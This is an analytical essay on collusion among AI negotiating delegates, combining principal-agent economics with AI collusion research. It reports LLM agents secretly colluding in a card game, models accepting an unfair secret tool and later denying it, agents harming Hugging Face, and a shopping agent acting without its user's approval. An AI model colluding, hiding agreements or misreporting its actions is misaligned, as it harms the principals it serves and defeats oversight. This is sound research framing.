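# Can AI delegates with no personal stake collude, or do they only share a bias toward agreement?

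## AI delegates, their principals, and a deal that harms both

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or makes decisions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The term comes from economics, where the principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone to act in another's interest when the other cannot watch everything they do. Homeowners have this problem with estate agents, and shareholders have it with managers. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) describes the standard framework, in which agents pursue private ends. An estate agent wants the commission, for example, and an economist can predict much of the agent's behaviour from that fact alone. An AI delegate earns no wage or commission, so if two of them bargain and settle on terms that leave both principals worse off, it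 is not obvious what to call the result or how to model it.

Consumers have only recently had access to delegates that bargain. On 8 September 2026 Meta announced Muse, a personal agent for users in the United States (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, it reads its user's email, negotiates for the user and pays with the user's card. PPC Land reports that Meta expects it to help users sell a car for more and lower a bill, among other things. Companies use delegates too, mostly for purchasing. Pactum, which sells negotiating agents, says on its website that Walmart has used them to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, and Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats the claim. Pactum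 also says in a press release (2026) that its customers include over 50 of the world's largest enterprises. In a survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), only 31% of consumers were likely to let an AI agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

In many of these uses a human still bargains on the other side. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran with delegates on both sides. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude delegate with $100 to spend. The delegates posted listings in a workplace chat channel, haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. No human approved the deals, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend for the real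 world. Afterwards the employees brought in the goods and swapped them.

Suppose two delegates in a market like this one close a deal, and both principals, once they learn the terms and their alternatives, would rather have had no deal. One explanation is that the delegates colluded, cooperating with each other against their principals. Economists usually explain collusion between agents by hidden payments. A language model has no evident use for a payment, so anyone who attributes the deal to collusion must either find something else that the delegates gain or define collusion so that it requires no gain. The other explanation is a shared bias toward closing deals, perhaps because developers trained both delegates to be agreeable. In that case the delegates exchange only offers, and each would have accepted equally bad terms from a stranger.

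Collusion and a shared bias toward agreement could each explain the same bad deal, but they need different fixes. If the delegates were colluding, a principal would want to inspect what they send each other or change which delegates meet. Inspection would find nothing if the delegates only shared a bias, so the principal would have to correct or replace its delegate.

### A sale at 80

A deal harms a principal if it leaves them worse off than their outside option, which is what they would get if the negotiation ended without a deal.

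A buyer values a good at 100 and can buy it elsewhere for 75. A seller has one unit, which costs 60 to supply, and another customer will pay 85 for it. The buyer and seller each send a delegate, and the delegates agree on a price of 80.

The buyer pays 80 for a good it values at 100, a gain of 20, but would have gained 25 by buying elsewhere for 75. The seller receives 80 for a good that costs it 60, also a gain of 20, but would have gained 25 by selling to the other customer for 85. Each principal is 5 worse off than if the delegates had made no deal. The principals may not notice, because the price is halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation, and each delegate could truthfully report a gain of 20.

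No other price would have left both sides better off than their outside options. At a price *p*, the buyer's gain over the outside option is (100 − *p*) − 25, or 75 − *p*. The seller's is (*p* − 60) − 25, or *p* − 85. These gains add up to −10 at any price.

| Price | Buyer, compared with no deal | Seller, compared with no deal | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +5 | −15 | −10 |
| 75 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
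| 80 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| 85 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 | −15 | +5 | −10 |

The valuation of 100 and the cost of 60 cancel out of the sum. They would matter if one of the principals had no alternative trade, but both have one, so the buyer should pay no more than 75 and the seller should accept no less than 85. The price determines only how the loss of 10 is divided between them, and at any price strictly between 75 and 85, both bear part of it.

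For both principals to lose, each delegate must accept a price worse than its own principal's alternative. If the seller's delegate holds out for 85 and only the buyer's delegate leans toward agreement, the deal closes at 85 or above, so the buyer loses at least 10 and the seller loses nothing. A leaning toward agreement in one delegate therefore does not explain the sale at 80, but the same leaning in both could.

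The example assumes that outside options are certain, and real ones often aren't. Suppose the customer who offers 85 has only an 80% chance of buying, and that otherwise the seller keeps the unit and saves the cost. The seller's outside option is then worth 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average, the same as the sale at 80, so the seller's delegate does no harm by accepting. Nobody can therefore tell from the price alone whether a deal should have gone ahead. Anthropic's interviews collected the prices that people hoped for and would pay, which is useful to a delegate but does not establish what each person could have got elsewhere. One participant's delegate bought him the same snowboard he already owned. That looks like a purchase he would have declined, though the colleague who sold it was presumably content with the deal.

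### A sale that creates value

Most ordinary sales are different because some prices leave both sides better off. The example becomes such a sale if the buyer's other supplier asks 90 and the seller's other customer offers only 70. The buyer then gains 90 − *p* over the outside option, and the seller gains *p* − 70. Their combined gain is 20 at every price, and both gain at any price between 70 and 90. At 80, each gains 10.

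In this sale, a soft delegate hurts its own principal and helps the other one by the same amount. If the buyer's delegate gives way until the price reaches 88, the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 18. If it gives way until the price reaches 93, the buyer is 3 worse off than with no deal, and the seller is 23 better off.

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran the same market four times with different models as delegates. In one run, the seller's delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and it sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sold the same bike for the same owner to the same buyer for $38. In the second sale, the seller received $27 less and the buyer saved that amount. On average, across items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median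 price was $12. The participants did not seem to notice, rating deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties.

Some experiments on AI bargaining build this division of a fixed sum into the design. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buyer and seller delegates negotiate over real products, from electronics to houses. They treated the negotiation as a zero-sum game, in which each side's gain is the other's loss, and found that users with weaker models got worse deals. Some delegates also broke their instructions, with buyers exceeding the budget and sellers going below wholesale cost. One of the five budget levels comes close to the sale at 80. It set the buyer's budget at 80% of the seller's wholesale cost, so any deal had to break at least one limit. With a cost of 60 and a budget of 48, a price of 55 would break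 both. But a budget is not the same as an outside option. A buyer with nowhere else to go may still be glad to pay 55 for something worth 100 to him, so a broken limit shows that a delegate disobeyed but doesn't prove that its principal was harmed.

A principal can guard against a soft delegate by sending a tougher one. In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that a principal often does better with a bargaining agent who is less desperate to reach agreement. They also see a danger if everyone follows this advice, because an AI system's preferences are far easier to choose than a human agent's. In the sale with alternatives at 90 and 70, a buyer's delegate that refuses to pay more than 75 and a seller's delegate that refuses less than 85 will part without a deal. The principals forgo the 20 they could have shared, but each still gets the value of their outside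 option.

Delegates can leave both principals below their outside options only by closing a deal that should never have gone ahead, as at 80, or by adding wasteful terms to a sound deal. A term is wasteful when one side loses more from it than the other gains. The payment terms that Pactum's agents negotiate could be wasteful. If a supplier borrows at 12% a year and a retailer at 6%, giving the retailer two more months to pay an invoice of 100 costs the supplier 2 and saves the retailer 1, so together they lose 1. If the deal would otherwise have a joint gain of 20, both principals can still benefit, though by less than they might have. If the joint gain would have been 0.6, it becomes a joint loss of 0.4, and at some prices both principals lose.

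One of the first public complaints about Muse arose from badly arranged terms. In September 2026 the YouTuber Matt Robb had it sell a keyboard he had listed at 15 Canadian dollars. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* relays his account that Muse accepted a lowball offer, gave the buyer his address and arranged an evening pickup, all without telling him. The low price alone would have hurt Robb and helped the buyer, who was human. But because Robb didn't know about the pickup, the buyer waited outside for about twenty minutes and left him a negative rating, so the arrangement harmed them both. Robb's permission settings were partly at fault. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, adds that he had chosen "Allow Always" for messages to buyers, and that the message template contained the address he had entered himself. He still expected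 Muse to ask him before it accepted any particular offer.

### Harm to outsiders

Delegates can also harm people who have no delegate in the negotiation. Economists have studied this kind of harm for longer, under the name of collusion. In the standard case, competing sellers let software set their prices. Hadfield and Koh report that independent AI agents in repeated price-setting games have held prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence from Germany's retail petrol market, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Suppose that two sellers with costs of 60 would compete the price down to 65, but their pricing agents keep it at 80. Every customer who still buys pays the sellers 15 more, so the agents have served their principals well at the customers' expense.

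Researchers disagree about how much coordination counts as collusion. Some of the work that Hadfield and Koh survey attributes the high prices to a flaw in learning. In this account, the algorithms explore too few alternatives to discover that undercutting a rival would be profitable, so they settle at a high price. Hadfield and Koh also describe how AI systems can harm outsiders even without rivals. When AI systems buy for many consumers, their mistakes don't affect market prices if the mistakes are independent, average out to zero and come from buyers too small to move the market. If the systems all err in the same direction, prices can stop reflecting what people want.

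The sale at 80 can benefit outsiders. The supplier who would have sold to the buyer at 75 still has a unit, and the customer who would have paid the seller 85 still needs one. If those two find each other and also settle at 80, the supplier gets 5 more than before and the customer pays 5 less. Together they gain the 10 that the principals lost, although they took no part in the negotiation and cannot have paid the delegates for it.

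With pricing agents, a motive is easy to find, since their owners profit from high prices. In the sale at 80, neither owner profits, and the strangers gain only by luck, but the companies behind the delegates might still have a motive. Stocker and Lehr call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when their aims may shape an agent's conduct without the user's knowledge. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI development, told Axios that the company is exploring commerce as a further source of revenue. A platform that took a fixed fee on every closed deal would earn as much from the sale at 80 as from one that left both principals better off.

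## How side payments make collusion possible in economic theory

Classic economic models of delegation have one principal and one agent, so the agent has nobody to collude with. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), Tirole added a supervisor between them. Two of the three can then collude against the third, and Tirole worked out how much the principal loses as a result. A large literature on collusion inside organisations builds on this paper.

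In the model, a principal pays an agent to work but cannot see how hard the agent works. He therefore hires a supervisor, who produces nothing himself but can find out more about the agent's work and report on it. Tirole's examples include a foreman who watches workers for a manager and PhD advisers who give the economics profession their opinions of their students. In each case the supervisor can report something other than what he observed.

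Tirole distinguishes open ("overt") rewards from hidden ("covert") ones. An open reward depends only on what the principal, supervisor and agent can all see, namely the outcome of the work and the supervisor's report, and all three know about it when they sign their contracts. A hidden reward, also called a side transfer, passes between the supervisor and the agent where the principal cannot see it, or at least cannot act on it.

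### Counting faulty pieces

Tirole's main example is a workshop where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. Their true quality becomes known too late for the principal to base the worker's pay on it. A production engineer, acting as supervisor, counts the faulty pieces in a sample of fixed size and reports a number. He can hide faults but cannot invent them. If he finds five faulty pieces, he can report two and show those two as evidence, but the worker could successfully challenge a report of six.

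If all rewards are open, the principal can get an honest report by paying the engineer the same income whatever he reports, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. A fixed income is also the cheapest way to employ him, since he dislikes risk and will accept less for certainty. The principal then cuts the worker's pay as the number of reported faults rises, which gives the worker a reason to take care. Apart from the engineer's wage, the principal does exactly as well as if he had inspected the sample himself.

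Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. The worker earns 100 after a clean report and 80 after a report of faults (the numbers are not Tirole's). The engineer finds faults, and the worker offers him 5 to leave them out. The engineer's income is the same with either report, so he gains 5 by accepting, and the worker gains 15. The fixed income kept the engineer honest when there were no secret payments, but now it means a small bribe is enough to change his report. The worker can foresee this, so he has no reason to take care.

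The principal could try paying the engineer for each report of faults. This fails in Tirole's example, where money can change hands without loss. If the principal offers the engineer less than 20, the worker can outbid the principal. If the principal offers 20, the worker and the engineer together receive the same amount whether or not the engineer reports the faults. The engineer can then hand the 20 to the worker, who is no worse off for working badly. Tirole concludes that the principal cannot get the information at any price and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

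He calls the example extreme. If the principal can observe a result that varies with the quality of the work, tying the engineer's pay to it gives the engineer a reason to be strict. And if the result is money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the principal can take a fixed sum and leave the supervisor the rest. The supervisor then has no reason to cover for bad work, because he bears the loss.

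### The reward that beats a bribe

A bribe usually costs the payer more than it is worth to the recipient. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the three-person model to regulation, with the US Congress as principal, a regulatory agency as supervisor and a regulated firm as agent. The agency may discover that the firm's costs are low. If it hides this, Congress pays the firm as though its costs might be high, and the firm keeps the difference. Laffont and Tirole assume that a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ measures the waste. Waste arises because a cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, while a favor such as a dinner is worth less to an official than the money spent on it.

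If the firm has D at stake, at most D/(1 + λ) can therefore reach the agency. The share of a bribe's value that reaches the person who takes it is k = 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.25, k is 0.8.

The same reasoning applies in the workshop. Hiding the faults gains the worker D. The principal offers the engineer a reward s for reporting them. If the worker pays a bribe of t, he is left with D − t, while the engineer receives kt and gives up s. The worker will pay no more than D, and the engineer will accept no less than s/k. Both can gain only if s/k is less than D, which is the same as saying that s is less than kD. The difference, kD − s, is the coalition surplus, the total that colluding agents gain by departing together from what the principal wants (here in terms of what reaches the engineer). A contract is collusion-proof if no group of agents can gain by a side deal. In the workshop this requires

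s ≥ kD.

With D = 20 and k = 0.8, the reward must be at least 16. If the principal offers only 10, any bribe between 12.5 and 20 leaves both the worker and the engineer better off. If the worker pays 15, for example, he keeps 5 of his 20, and the engineer receives 12 instead of 10. If the principal offers 16, the worker would have to pay the full 20 to match it and gain nothing. *Lecture on Contract Theory*, a set of notes that follows Laffont and Tirole's 1991 article, states the condition in the same form. The supervisor receives kt when the agent pays t, and the reward is k times the agent's stake.

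The principal still keeps 4 that he would have lost without the report, because he cuts the worker's pay by 20 and pays the engineer 16. At k = 0.5 he would pay the engineer 10 and keep 10. At k = 1 he would keep nothing, which agrees with Tirole's example of transfers without loss. The condition covers a bribe that the worker offers after the engineer has found the faults, but it may not stop the two from agreeing beforehand that the worker will be careless and share in the engineer's rewards.

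The principal can reduce what the worker has at stake instead of outbidding the bribe. If he cuts the worker's pay by only 5 for faults, a reward of 4 is enough, though the worker then has less reason to be careful. Laffont and Tirole conclude that organisations respond to the threat of capture by lowering the stakes in this way. Tirole had already used the same idea to explain bureaucratic rules. For example, a rule may bar a foreman from excusing a worker's absence even when he knows the worker has a good reason. The rule leads to some bad decisions, but it removes the worker's reason to bribe the foreman.

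The share k need not be fixed. Tirole (1992), in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations*, took the costs of side dealing as given. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives them from the supervisor's dislike of risk and finds that they depend on the size of the stake. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, find another source of friction in what the colluders do not know about each other. In a simple example, the engineer cannot tell whether the worker has 20 or 6 at stake and thinks the two equally likely. The worker would always pay 6 but would pay 20 only half the time, which brings in 10 on average, so the engineer demands 20. A worker with only 6 at stake then refuses, and the principal gets the engineer's report, although a bribe of 5 would have suited both colluders. A supervisor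 who knows everything about the agent faces no such friction, so in their model he is as useless to the principal as one who knows nothing.

### Payment without money

Tirole models the hidden transfers as money for convenience, but thinks that most of them take other forms, because a cash payment is evidence of a side deal. A PhD student who gives his adviser money looks suspicious, whereas one who does research for the adviser may only be following local custom.

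Tirole's examples mostly involve favours. Workers can make a foreman's life easier by not striking or complaining, and they can blame higher management when things go wrong. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. Affection and respect can also serve as side payments, and so can a later job, as when a defence contractor hires a civil servant it has dealt with. The principal may see the hiring and still be unable to prove collusion, because the contractor can say it wanted the civil servant's talent. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer jobs to bribes because other regulators can see the jobs, which makes the firm's unspoken promise to reward leniency easier to believe.

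No court will enforce such a bargain, so the colluders need some other reason to keep it. Tirole emphasises repetition, since a foreman and a worker who will deal with each other for years can each punish a broken promise later. The worker also knows how hard he worked, so he can tell whether the foreman covered for him, while the principal can hardly tell whether the foreman was loyal. For short relationships, Tirole points to social custom, a "sense of honor" and the reluctance to hurt someone face to face. An organisation can therefore weaken collusion by keeping relationships short. Tirole gives this as part of the reason organisations use outside consultants and move managers between jobs. He adds the example of a journal's anonymous referee, who deals with an author only once.

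Two AI delegates that negotiate a single sale and never meet again could not rely on repeated dealings to sustain collusion. People disagree about whether an AI system could value a favour or anything else another delegate might offer.

### Agents with nothing to hand over

Agents who would like to bribe each other may not have the means. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, consider an architect who draws up plans and a builder who carries them out. The builder can tell from the plans whether the architect worked hard, but the principal learns only whether the project succeeds.

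The principal could ask the builder to report on the architect, and pay the architect only if the report is good and the project succeeds. The builder's wage would not depend on what he reports. If nobody colludes, this can get both to work hard. But an architect who has been lazy will offer the builder a bribe to keep quiet, and the builder will take it because an honest report earns him nothing extra. So far this is the same problem as in the workshop example, with the builder in the engineer's role.

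The difference is that neither man has any money of his own. Baliga and Sjöström also rule out negative wages, so an agent can pay a bribe only out of wages he has received. Suppose the architect earns 10 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and lazy plans succeed half the time. The most he can promise the builder is then worth 5 on average. This limit can leave the agents unable to divide a joint gain in a way that suits both, so they pass up a side deal that would have raised their total income. The principal can exploit this by changing how he splits a given wage bill between them.

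Baliga and Sjöström also describe a scheme in which the principal pays wages in secret and at random, sometimes paying nothing. An agent who has promised a bribe can then claim that his wage never came, so his promise is worth little. They doubt that a court could enforce such a contract.

Some AI delegates, such as those in Anthropic's market, control money. A buyer's delegate could overpay as a favour to the seller's delegate, but the extra money would go to the seller. So a delegate may be able to transfer money and still have no way to enrich another delegate.

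### The argument that delegates without a stake cannot collude

The theory offers a fairly simple argument that AI delegates are safe from collusion:

1. Agents collude only if each of them gains from it, compared with doing what its principal wants.
2. An agent can gain either because it has a personal stake in the outcome or because it receives a side transfer that is worth something to it.
3. An AI delegate has no personal stake in the outcome, and no side transfer is worth anything to it.
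4. So AI delegates do not collude.

In the sale at 80, the buyer could have bought elsewhere for 75 and the seller could have sold elsewhere for 85, so each lost 5. Suppose first that both delegates are human, and that the buyer's delegate knows about the supplier at 75 but the buyer does not. The delegate can leave this supplier out of his report, as the engineer could hide the faults. The seller's delegate earns a commission of 4 on any sale he closes himself, but the customer who would pay 85 deals with a colleague, who would earn the same commission on that sale. The seller's delegate therefore gains 4 if the buyer's delegate keeps quiet about the other supplier, so D = 4. With k = 0.8, up to 3.2 of this can reach the buyer's delegate.

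The buyer can prevent the deal by rewarding his delegate with at least 3.2 for reporting the cheaper supplier. The reward is worth paying because buying at 75 saves the buyer 5. If he instead pays a fixed wage, believing that a delegate without a commission has no reason to cheat, the delegate still has a reason to take the bribe.

If AI systems replace both delegates, the seller's delegate earns no commission, so D = 0, and the buyer's delegate has no use for a bribe, so k = 0. Either zero alone makes kD zero, so the buyer doesn't need to pay a reward. This would be true even if the seller kept his human salesman with the commission of 4, because the salesman could offer nothing that the buyer's delegate could use.

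This is the best case for the argument, and it depends on the zeros being exact. If k were 0.01 instead of 0, the salesman could give the buyer's delegate a benefit of 0.04. A tiny reward from the buyer would outweigh it, but a buyer who offers none has no protection. Some critics also dispute the third premise by naming things an AI system might value, and the first premise leaves out agents who cooperate because they share a goal.

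### What an indifferent delegate does

If all the premises hold, the buyer's delegate gains nothing by closing at 80, and nothing by refusing and sending the buyer to the supplier at 75. It is indifferent between the two, and the theory of incentives does not determine what an indifferent agent will do.

Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. Tirole's engineer on a fixed income has no reason to lie or to tell the truth, and Tirole assumes he tells the truth. Baliga and Sjöström explicitly make a similar assumption, that a builder who is indifferent between working and shirking will work. This does little harm with human agents, because the principal can remove the indifference for almost no money. Tirole notes in his appendix that an arbitrarily small extra payment for reporting faults makes the engineer strictly prefer the truth, as long as no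 rewards are secret.

This remedy does not work for a delegate that has no use for money. If k is zero for that reason, a reward from the delegate's own principal is as worthless to it as a bribe from the other side. The buyer could promise it 0.01 or 1,000 for reporting the supplier at 75, and it would still be indifferent.

A delegate with nothing at stake acts on whatever slight leaning it has. Suppose the buyer's delegate has a small inclination ε toward closing deals, measured on the same scale as the rewards. A human delegate who stands to earn 3.2 for reporting the cheaper supplier will refuse the deal at 80 as long as ε is less than 3.2. A delegate with nothing at stake will close the deal if ε is just 0.001 and refuse it if ε is −0.001. If the leaning is toward the principal's interest, the delegate acts as the economists assume.

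Developers can influence this leaning through training, which serves the same purpose as Tirole's small extra payment. But the developer chooses the training, and the principal usually cannot adjust it from one negotiation to the next. Training can also create a leaning that nobody intended, for instance if it rewards a model for being agreeable.

If both delegates lean slightly toward closing, the sale goes through at 80. Neither has paid the other, and neither could have used a payment. The contract meets the condition for being collusion-proof, because kD and the reward are both zero, but the two principals together are 10 worse off. So even if the argument from no stake is correct, it shows only that the delegates did not act against their principals for payment, and the principals still have no assurance that their delegates will refuse a bad deal.

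On a strict reading, a delegate's leaning could count as a very small stake, because it is in some sense a preference for one outcome over another. The third premise would then be false, but it still would not follow that the delegates had colluded, as commissions show.

### Two commissions

In the earlier example of human delegates and the sale at 80, suppose the buyer and the seller each pay their delegate a commission of 4 for closing. Suppose also that if the talks fail, the buyer orders from the cheaper supplier himself, so his delegate earns nothing. Both delegates now want a deal at almost any price. They agree on 80 and each collects 4, while each principal is 5 worse off, even without counting the commissions.

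The delegates have not formed a coalition, even though their total gain of 8 from a deal that harmed both principals looks like a coalition surplus. The buyer's delegate signs because the buyer pays him to sign, and he would sign with any seller who offered the same terms. He doesn't need to know how the seller's delegate is paid, and he gives that delegate nothing for signing. Each delegate has an ordinary conflict of interest with his own principal, and these separate conflicts produce a bad deal because they arise in the same negotiation.

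The distinction matters because a principal can remove his delegate's conflict of interest by changing the delegate's pay, without learning anything about the other side. Suppose the seller's delegate still earns 4 for closing. He may offer a bribe to the buyer's delegate, who would receive 80% of its value.

| How the buyer pays his delegate | No bribe on offer | Bribe worth up to 3.2 to the buyer's delegate |
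|---|---|---|
| 4 for closing any deal | Accepts 80 | Accepts 80 |
| Fixed wage | Indifferent, so economists assume that he refuses | Accepts 80 |
| Fixed wage, plus 3.5 for reporting a cheaper supplier | Refuses | Refuses |

If parallel conflicts are the only problem, abolishing the commission is enough, provided the indifferent delegate leans toward honesty. If the other side is offering bribes, the buyer must also pay for the report. He is still better off, because the reward of 3.5 is less than the 5 he saves.

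Delegates on commission can also go on to collude. Suppose the buyer's delegate would normally hold out for a better price, because a customer who feels overcharged may dismiss him, and that risk outweighs a single commission. The seller's delegate promises to make the next three purchases easy, and in return the buyer's delegate accepts a price of 80. The promise is one of Tirole's non-monetary transfers, enforced by the delegates' repeated dealings. The buyer's delegate would not have made the same concession to a salesman he never expected to meet again.

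## Definitions of collusion with and without a gain for the colluders

Economic theory distinguishes collusion from a pair of separate commissions by the presence of a side deal from which both delegates gain. AI researchers often define collusion differently, and some do not require a gain. Whether a delegate with no personal stake can collude therefore depends partly on the definition.

### Definitions that require a gain

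In the economic definition, agents collude when they make a side deal that their principals cannot see or cannot act on, that harms at least one principal, and that leaves each agent better off than acting as its own principal wants. As in the workshop, a bribe can meet this definition only if the principal's reward for honesty is less than kD.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the gain but dropped the side deal. They model agents as players in a game with many steps, in which each player sees only part of what is going on and collects rewards as the game proceeds. A joint policy π specifies how every player acts. The utility U^i(π) is the total reward that player i can expect under it, with later rewards counting for less. A joint policy π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to another policy π if there are at least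 two colluders and at least one victim, nobody is both, and

- U^j(π′) > U^j(π) for every colluder j
- U^i(π′) < U^i(π) for every victim i.

It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could get more by changing its own policy alone.

This definition does not require secrecy or intention. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), Foxabbott and colleagues left out secrecy because the harm is the same without it. They left out intention to avoid assuming that artificial systems have any.

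The weak version is easy to apply when the rules of a game award points. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies it to Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which four language models play cards face down and each may challenge the player before it. Two of the four could open a private channel. Once they had it, their challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307, and nearly three quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge the partner. The partners' reward rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the average for the other two players fell from 3.89 to 3.06. Both inequalities hold, so the partners colluded in the weak sense. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test for strong collusion, because language models need not play equilibrium strategies. They ran these games only with small open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters.

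### Tacit collusion

In tacit collusion, firms have no side deal, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to punish a cut.

Suppose two sellers have costs of 60, ten customers a week buy from whichever seller is cheaper, and prices move in steps of 5. If both sellers charge 80, they share the customers and each earns 5 × 20 = 100 a week. A seller who cuts to 75 gets all ten customers and earns 150 that week. The other seller then drops to 65 permanently, the seller who cut first has to match that price, and each earns 25 a week. After two weeks, the seller who cut first has made 175, compared with 200 if he had stayed at 80.

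How much the seller cares about the future also matters. If he values a profit next week at δ times the same profit now, he keeps the price at 80 as long as

100/(1 − δ) ≥ 150 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. The sellers need not exchange a word, and the ten customers together pay 150 a week more than they would at 65.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as following a plan that punishes any player who departs from it and leaves a third party worse off than ordinary one-round competition would. Learning algorithms can meet this definition even if nobody programmed the punishments. Algorithms that settle at a high price because they never discovered that undercutting is profitable do not meet it, since no threat of punishment keeps them there.

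It can be hard to tell from prices alone whether firms are colluding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, cites a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The report treats this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted in order to collude. Tacit collusion would produce higher margins, but the margins do not show whether a station that cut its price would have faced retaliation.

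Tacit collusion needs no payment between the colluders, so a ban on such payments would not prevent it. Each colluder still gains, as in the example, where each seller earns 75 a week more than under competition. Like Tirole's foreman and worker, the sellers also have to deal with each other repeatedly, and they must be able to see each other's prices.

### Definitions that do without the gain

Rose and colleagues wanted a definition for detecting collusion among language models, and they objected to basing it on utility. Foxabbott and colleagues' inequalities require a known set of incentives for each agent, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent incentives. Rose and colleagues also consider the agents' own view of their gains irrelevant. They focus on whether the agents take actions that the platform's operator, or whoever else is responsible, considers harmful. They cite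 the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents harmed the company without obviously benefiting themselves.

They also object to fixed roles, because an agent may collude at one point in a game and not at another. Their own definition therefore applies at a moment in time. A group of two or more agents colludes at time t if it meets three conditions:

1. Communication: all members have communicated with one another by time t. This can happen through intermediaries or by observing what the others did earlier.
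2. Harmful action: the communication induces every member to take the harmful action.
3. Causality: for each member there is some communication without which it would not have taken the harmful action.

Checking the causal condition requires rerunning the interaction with a message removed, which is often impossible, so Rose and colleagues adopt a weaker version for the rest of their paper. In this version, the communication and the harmful action need only occur together. They describe agents that act alike without communicating as coordinating rather than colluding.

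The communication condition is broad because agents can collude without saying so. In one set of experiments to which Rose and colleagues applied their detectors, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a definition that required an explicit agreement in the transcript would have missed nearly all of them.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion more broadly still, as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. (Hammond also co-wrote the 2023 paper with Foxabbott.) Most definitions assume that colluders have some reason to compete and gain by setting it aside. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems might instead have complementary interests and cooperate easily. The problem is then that they are jointly misaligned, meaning that together they pursue something their developers or users do not want.

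The word "unwanted" does not specify by whom. Algorithms that keep petrol prices high may please station owners but will not please drivers. In a negotiation, principals want their delegates to cooperate when a deal would benefit both sides. Two delegates might exchange the same messages and settle on 80 in two sales, one where both principals have good outside options and one where both have poor ones. The definition would count only the first as collusion, although the delegates behaved identically.

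In everyday use, collusion means a secret agreement. Hammond and colleagues note that the word usually refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, a 2025 paper on collusion among AI agents in social media and online shopping, defines it as secret coordination against the rules that the system's designer intended, which benefits the colluding agents at the expense of others. Removing the benefit from this definition leaves an agreement that the parties hide from someone it affects.

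### Intention and secrecy

Secrecy is a useful criterion for collusion because AI agents now routinely cooperate on ordinary work. Agents that build software together agree on many things and have no reason to hide them. If agents hide an agreement from the person they work for, that is some evidence that they expect the person to object.

Foxabbott and colleagues make the good point in reply that a principal loses as much from an open agreement as from a hidden one. Secrecy also fits tacit collusion badly, because the prices are public and the sellers have no agreement to hide. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* nevertheless says that secret coordination can be tacit, so it must be using "secretly" loosely. An agent's own account also does not settle whether it is hiding something. Zeng and Rudzicz found that a model could accept a secret tool, still have access to it, and later deny having accepted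 it. They recommend checking system records.

Intention is harder to leave out of the definition, because it ordinarily distinguishes a conspiracy from a coincidence. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which takes a legal perspective, says it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. Hammond and colleagues raise the same difficulty for basic systems such as trading algorithms.

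Before play began, Zeng and Rudzicz offered language models a secret tool and told them that it was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging the unfairness in their explanations, which looks a lot like intent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every such offer, always accepted the same tool, a private channel, when the offer described it neutrally. Zeng and Rudzicz saw a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. If a change of wording can reverse the decision, it is hard to separate what these models intend toward the other players from how they respond to a description.

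### Four cases

The definitions agree about bribery but about little else. The table applies them to the sale at 80, where each principal had a better alternative, and to agents that jointly harm an outsider. It does not distinguish between AI and human delegates.

| Definition | One delegate bribes the other to close at 80 | Two copies of one model close at 80 after ordinary offers | Two delegates each close at 80 for a commission | Agents coordinate against an outsider with no evident gain |
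|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side deal from which each party gains (economic) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Higher utility for colluders, lower for victims (Foxabbott and colleagues) | Yes | Depends on the utility assumed | Yes | No, unless success at the task counts as utility |
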